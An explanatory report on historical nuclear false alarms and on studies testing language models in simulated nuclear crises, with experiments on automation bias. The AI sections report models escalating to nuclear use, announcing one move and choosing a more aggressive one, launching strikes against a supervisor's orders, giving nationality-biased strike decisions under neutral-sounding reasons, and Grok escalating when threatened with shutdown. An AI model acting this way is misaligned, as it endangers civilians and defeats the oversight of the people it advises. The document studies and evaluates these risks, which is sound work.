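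Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces reacted. Brown wrote that they did not raise their alert, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the records but also a reason to reassure the president. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that the alarm woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m., and that Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter. Brown's report includes no such call, and researchers have since doubted the story.

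The false alarms of June 1980 came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to other command centres to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting. On 3 June the false missile counts reached Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence from official documents that do not always agree.

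| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a first conference |
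| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific forces' airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that staff at every command centre had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and screens at different centres showed different attacks. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The alert still lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say the 02:49 conference was held to end the incident by telling everyone that there was no threat. That is hard to reconcile with its effect, because it put a command aircraft in the air after NORAD had already called the alarm false.

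Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages, and kept its alert going for about 13 minutes after the other officers had closed their conference. SAC had a human in the loop throughout, but Podvig concludes that this guarantees little, since officers who could see that the sensors were blank still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists did not cover what to do when they distrusted a display.

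NORAD and SAC made sensible repairs. NORAD changed the line-check message and added a display of its own transmissions, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the sensors before alerting crews. NORAD also moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but their superiors had refused for lack of money.

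### Petrov, Perimeter and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The crew at the satellite command centre found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. Within minutes the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, which could happen only near an equinox.

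Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House includes the incident among its cases of near nuclear use. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov did. The alarm had probably gone up the chain automatically, and there were three higher command levels to assess it. If they had all believed it, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which only makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The leadership would normally have waited to give that order until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Petrov still showed courage in contradicting a computer that the Soviet military was proud of, without knowing what the officers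 above him would do.

If Soviet leaders waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first ones might kill everyone with authority to respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to solve this problem. A preliminary command would also authorise a reserve command post to order retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. The post would then launch rockets that broadcast the order to missile silos, bypassing the rest of the command chain.

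According to Podvig, Perimeter needed someone in the chain of command to assess the situation, contrary to the common belief that it could work with nobody involved. He says Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on in a period of threat and told the enemy, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. The National Security Archive similarly describes a semi-automatic system with a few officers in a deep bunker. It isn't known how much freedom those officers had to refuse, or how Russia has changed the system since. A few people cut off from their government, with instruments indicating nuclear explosions, would not have been a strong check on a machine's error.

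A research rocket caused the false alarm of 25 January 1995. Scientists had launched the Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the aurora. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it looked like an American Trident missile to a Russian radar crew. A Trident fired from the waters off northern Norway could have reached Moscow in about ten minutes. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

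In the standard version, which the US European Command (EUCOM) repeats in its own history, aides then brought President Boris Yeltsin the nuclear suitcase. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it. Podvig finds no disinterested source to confirm this and some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin only after the event. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) compares the accounts of a former CIA official, who described the incident as the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and a former Russian diplomat. The diplomat agreed that the alarm reached the suitcase but said that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake. Yeltsin does not issue even the preliminary command in any account.

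### Errors that ended in a launch

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system twice killed friendly airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile diving at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification request, got no answer and fired, killing both men on board. A British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not check the wider air picture, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

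About two days later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the plane destroyed a Patriot radar, hurting no one. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed an American navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had tracked as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready, thinking that a human would still decide whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

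The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later observed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that some 60 Patriot units were monitoring airspace where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many flights, some false alarms were likely, and here the crews acted on them.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. The flight lasted less than seven minutes, and the missile was over Pakistan for under four of them. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but did not stop it. India publicly admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An Indian inquiry later blamed departures from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed three officers.

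Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. India had fired a single missile in peacetime, with no warhead and no obvious target. An accidental launch would have been much harder to tell from a deliberate one in May 2025, when India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases.

### Why people caught some errors and not others

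In the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had several minutes to decide, no particular reason to expect a war that night, and other evidence to compare with the computer's conclusion, such as a blank radar screen or a satellite picture. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and was already at war. The computer's classification of the aircraft was plausible, and the crew had little to check it against.

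Patriot crews also faced different stakes from nuclear officers. A Patriot crew may die if it waits too long, and a mistaken shot kills one or two people, whereas an officer who helps start a nuclear war by mistake kills millions. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence that trained people will follow a machine under pressure, a tendency psychologists have also measured in experiments. They are weaker evidence that nuclear commanders would do the same.

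Soviet officers expected their equipment to fail, which was another protection. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If the system had been more reliable, it would have sent fewer false orders, but more command centres might have obeyed them.

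### What machine learning would change

None of these systems used AI in today's sense, but they were already complicated. NORAD's system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, according to the GAO. Its auditors warned that nobody could build a system to cover every exception. Podvig suspects that AI's opacity may differ only in degree from that of older technology.

Even a difference in degree could matter a great deal. Staff could recognise the chip's errors because they were absurd and differed from one command centre to the next. A machine-learning model that misinterpreted the sensor data might send every centre the same coherent and believable false warning of an attack. In 1980 a SAC officer could telephone NORAD, where staff could look at the sensor displays. Podvig imagines the officer looking instead at an AI-generated assessment. A call to NORAD might not establish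 whether the attack was real if the people there did not know how the model had produced the assessment.

A neural network would also be harder to repair. NORAD could replace a chip and change the format of a message, but what a neural network has learned is spread over a huge number of numerical settings. There may be no faulty part to replace, and retraining the network to correct one error can introduce others. At a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants agreed that people still know little about the conditions in which such models break down. They also worried that operators who rely on automation would lose the skills they need when it fails.

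An error might also come from outside the warning system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, is less concerned about automated launch than about mistakes that pass from one connected model to another. A language model used for ordinary intelligence work could influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners. The planners might not know that AI had contributed, whereas staff in 1980 knew which screen showed the strange numbers.

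Machine learning might have prevented some of the earlier false alarms, though. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, and one monitoring NORAD's outgoing messages would very probably have caught the random twos. A model trained on enough satellite data might have recognised the sunlight of 1983 if the data included an equinox with clouds in the right place. It would not have helped in 1995 unless it also had Norway's letter announcing the launch.

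### Safeguards or luck

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was on the whole reassuring, because people had caught the computer's mistake before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached the same conclusion about the 1980 alarms and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. Commanders could reverse the precaution of starting bomber engines, and an attack would have required many more decisions.

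Other officials were more worried. GAO witnesses told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, said in 1979 that false alarms were not rare and complained of complacency about them. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Soviet officers might also have detected the American alert and responded with their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could only express the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

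The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* stresses that tension was low in November 1979. That luck can't explain the whole record, because officers also recognised two later alarms as false when tension was higher. The June 1980 alarm followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the September 1983 alarm came weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. Independent sensors and the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions were deliberate safeguards. Luck mattered more in the form the errors took. If the clouds had produced 500 apparent launches instead of five, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubting them.

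The Soviet safeguard may also be weaker now. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning. Podvig thinks the procedures have probably not changed and that the wording may be meant to keep enemies uncertain.

The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that false alarms are safe. If the alarms of October and November 1979, the two of June 1980 and those of 1983 and 1995 each had the same independent chance of causing one, the fact that none did would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above 39 per cent per alarm. Counting NORAD's 147 conferences on possible threats instead lowers that limit to 2 per cent, but most of those were probably never dangerous.

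The American and Soviet counts of false alarms are both incomplete. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, though its staff guessed that there were two or three a year. The Soviet record comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, although Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. There is hardly any public record for the warning systems of China, India and Pakistan.

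## Tests of language models in simulated nuclear crises

The warning systems behind the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 reported apparent threats and left the response to people. A large language model can also recommend a response. Researchers have tested what models recommend in simulated crises by having them lead imaginary countries or advise real ones. The models use nuclear weapons in almost every game in some tests and hardly ever in others. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the test.

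*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models ran invented nations that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI noted that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people rate highly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger and models launched nuclear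 strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with teams of national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Players set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted significantly when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, however, so it can't show whether models are quicker than people to use nuclear weapons.

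### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much longer simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Alpha had more warheads and better missiles, while Beta had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

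Each turn began with a reflection phase, in which the model assessed the situation and judged whether its opponent usually did what it announced. In the forecast phase it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase it announced a move and then chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's announcements were mostly reliable at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels 60 to 70 per cent of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced.

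The models chose their moves from a 30-step escalation ladder, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each step but not its number. Whichever side chose the higher step gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won the game.

Payne also built in random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, even a verbal warning, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of pushing the move one to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the result and couldn't tell that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games.

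The table shows how often each model reached each level, including by accident.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling covers announcements, deployments and demonstrations that don't attack the enemy. Tactical use means a strike, usually on a military target. The count of tactical use may be slightly too high, because it includes every step from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of those steps are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

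Press reports blurred the difference between nuclear signalling and nuclear use, partly because the same percentage applied to both. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. At least one side reached tactical use in 20 of the 21 games, which is also 95 per cent. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put the signalling figure in the headline and the tactical-use figure further down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models had used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations, but the rates for individual models contradict this. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the models used nuclear weapons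 more often than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played Payne's game.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, only once by deliberate choice. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the instructions, the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The other two wars resulted from the accident rule, which escalated GPT-5.2's choice of a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Payne takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2's training still held it back from choosing all-out war. That is fair, but stopping one step short is not very safe when any accident at the level of a final warning leads to all-out war.

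No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even a symbolic one. The mildest move any of them made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. The rules help explain this result, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming, because the side that chose the lower step lost territory. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would cost the leader allies or invite new challenges. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical threshold.

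GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached tactical nuclear use once in six games and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight. Claude won six out of six without a deadline and two out of six with one. In one match, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won.

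Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. One story included a plot to overthrow the government and instructions for the leader to consider all options, including nuclear ones. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem much more cautious than it turned out to be.

### 380,000 answers about real countries

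Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the decision-maker was one of the nine nuclear states, and the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

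No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek made nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, was the least likely to choose a nuclear option, so a model's country of origin does not predict its behaviour.

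The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek that figure was 42 per cent, and most of its nuclear answers came from these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

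Models gave different advice to different countries in the same crisis. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Israel and India had the next-lowest rates, so a model would tend to suggest nuclear options more readily to Pakistan than to India.

Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because it may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China that they reviewed mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But a public threat is a poor guide to what a government should do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that states overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on others believing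 their threats. A model that has learned from those statements could repeat Pakistan's threats to its own leaders as advice.

Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five.

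How often a model recommended escalation was a poor guide to its other advice. Asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of its answers. On arms control, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. The question format partly explains this apparently very hawkish result. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

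### The same game in four languages

Rian Touchent, a researcher in Paris, tested whether the language of a question changes the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional mineral. The model chooses only the move in the tenth and last round, by which time Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons. Beta has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, so a launch is certain to win the game. According to the prompt, Alpha's leadership expects to win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

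Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed to launch. Alpha was losing in one version, level with its opponent in another, and so far ahead in the third that it would win without launching. Nine models played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often six of the models launched, as a percentage of their runs.

| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Level: English | Level: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
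|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 93 | 100 | 87 |

In some versions of the simulation, the Claude models and Gemini Pro were much less likely to launch when tested in Japanese instead of English. The change of language had little effect on models that launched nearly every time in English.

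The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent repeated the winning version with Claude Sonnet and told it which language to think in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The harmless instruction to reason in English apparently more than doubled the launch rate for English prompts, which had been only 40 per cent without it.

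Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of being bombed, leads models to consider the victims. The reasoning fits this explanation, as Claude Sonnet's Japanese answers often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives, though the prompt had not. But almost none of the 8,646 reasoning records mentioned Hiroshima, and using French also stopped Claude Sonnet from launching when it was winning. Gemini Pro launched every time in the winning version in French and Portuguese, compared with 53 per cent of the time in English.

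Language clearly affects the results, but it isn't clear why, and the effect of one language on one model can't be used to predict the effect of another language or the effect on another model. Touchent did not test Urdu, Hindi, Hebrew or Persian, the obvious languages to try for the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran.

### Why the results differ so much

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, reached tactical use in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers for Jensen and colleagues. Since the model was the same, most of the difference in these rates must come from the tests.

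Much, but not all, of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues arises because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent, nearly five times the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model.

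Repeated play also lets a crisis build up. In Payne's game, a model that held back lost ground and then faced an opponent with more reason to press on. In the benchmark, each question describes a new crisis, so the model's last answer has no effect on the next one it faces.

The tests also used different countries. When the states were real, models referred to their known policies. Payne's states were invented, and the instructions gave Beta's leader a doctrine of threatening massive retaliation. That doctrine could have pushed the models towards escalation, although Payne found that each model kept its own style whichever side it played.

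A goal of winning may be the strongest influence on whether models use nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a small experiment in which models controlled two nuclear states with a long-running border dispute. The models could set their own aims and describe their moves freely. They found ways out of the crisis, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They still avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

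League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their result is only tentative evidence, but it fits the other results. Touchent's prompt told models to win and set no penalty for a launch, and most models launched. Payne's rules rewarded the side that escalated further and included no separate penalty for civilian deaths. The benchmark had no score, and models almost never recommended nuclear use.

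The menu of options is another possible cause, since it can suggest moves that a model would not have thought of and leave out better ones. League and Dawson let their models write their own moves and set no goal in the early games, so they can't tell which of these kept those games calm. The share of nuclear options is probably not the explanation, since it was a third in Payne's menu and two-fifths in the benchmark's. When models could reject the benchmark's options, they did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Across all four subjects, only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element.

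The choice of model still matters. In the English runs of the level version of Touchent's game, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did, although they had the same rules and goal. Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. That is plausible, but all these models were probably trained on much of the same strategic literature, so it can't easily explain why they differ.

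Training on human feedback may explain some of the differences. Payne suggests that it made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overrode the effect, though Panda and Reddie misdescribe Payne as suggesting that it makes models escalate. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues, the one model without such training escalated the most, which supports Payne's suggestion.

League and Dawson propose testing one version of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. Until someone does it, the 95 per cent figure is best read as describing Payne's game as well as the three models that played it. Another set of simulations, reported in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, had different results. Models usually kept nuclear use limited,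 and most games ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

### Tests of newer models

The closest thing to a replication of these studies with newer models is an informal one on a personal blog. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) tested recent versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In one game, a nuclear strike scored best whatever the other side did, although both sides would score much higher if they cooperated. Mistral destroyed its opponent even when the opponent had made no threat. An older Mistral model behaved much the same way in Touchent's tests, so newer models don't all seem to have become more cautious when a game rewards a strike.

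Another of Fitoussi's tests is closer to the religious conflicts in the Middle East, although it involves no nuclear weapons. An enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in 3 of 32 when they were Israeli. It struck in all 12 runs when it played Israel against Iran and never when it played Iran against Israel, although only the names had changed.

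Its explanations never mentioned nationality. They cited proportionality and the laws of war to justify opposite conclusions from the same facts. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly. One person ran this test with one scenario, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight, but the comparison is simple and the difference is very large. The result also suggests that an officer couldn't detect such a bias by reading the model's reasons, and would have to swap the countries and ask again.

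Fitoussi also put an AI in charge of a minor naval dispute. All five models chose a diplomatic protest every time. Fitoussi then told them that parliament would shut the AI down and replace it with equally competent diplomats if it de-escalated again. Four of the models still de-escalated in almost every run. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and kept doing so when Fitoussi raised the stated risk of war from 10 to 60 per cent. An armed force would be unlikely to give its AI adviser such a warning, but it also might not think to test for this response.

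### What the tests show about advice and command

These experiments are most useful to someone deciding whether to put a language model into a decision-support system. They show that a model's advice can depend on things irrelevant to the crisis, such as the language it reasons in, and can differ between identical runs. An officer who asked for options once would not know that the next run might have recommended something quite different. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but not which answer was right.

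The tests also show which conditions a buyer should vary before trusting a system. A model that shows restraint in an open-ended crisis may show less when it faces a deadline, or when it acts for Pakistan instead of the United States. Jensen and colleagues add that a working system has its own instructions, documents and tools, so it may behave differently from the bare model and needs separate tests. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), by their partner Scale AI, presents the benchmark as a way to examine models before governments use them to inform decisions, and opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions at all.

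The tests are a much weaker guide to what would happen in a real command system. In Payne's games the model was the leader, and its choice took effect at once. A real leader would hear from officers and ministers, could ignore the software, and would have family in a target city. Payne accepts that nobody is proposing to give language models this role. Finding out how far leaders would follow a model's advice requires separate experiments with people.

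The tests also looked like games to the models. Touchent presented the task as an academic simulation because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. A model might also refuse in a real crisis, which would be safer than recommending a launch but would not help a leader who relied on it. Or it might repeat patterns from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

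These games also cannot show how human leaders behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie argue that the games produce data only about language models. That view may be too strict if leaders come to rely on such models, but it holds for Payne's findings on deterrence, because the opponents that ignored nuclear threats in three-quarters of cases were software with nothing to lose.

The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. No people played Payne's or Touchent's games, and no experts have answered the benchmark's questions. The models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers, but experienced officials given the same scenarios and the same five options might choose it just as often.

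## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice and automated threats

Governments that promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can stop them from noticing. People may also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, while the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

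### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned whether their answers were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

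After each participant answered a question, an adviser recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Its advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answers.

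Participants switched 23 per cent of the time when they could. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. The rate was about 20 per cent at the bottom of this scale, peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little more, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are small, though, and the figure for the top of the scale depends on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions right.

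Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers in response to AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested mainly affected those who already trusted AI.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was right. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. The study is better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine than of how often they defer when they shouldn't.

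### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the civilians hardly did.

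Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets came from one country and the civilians from nine, and the surveys were three years apart. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

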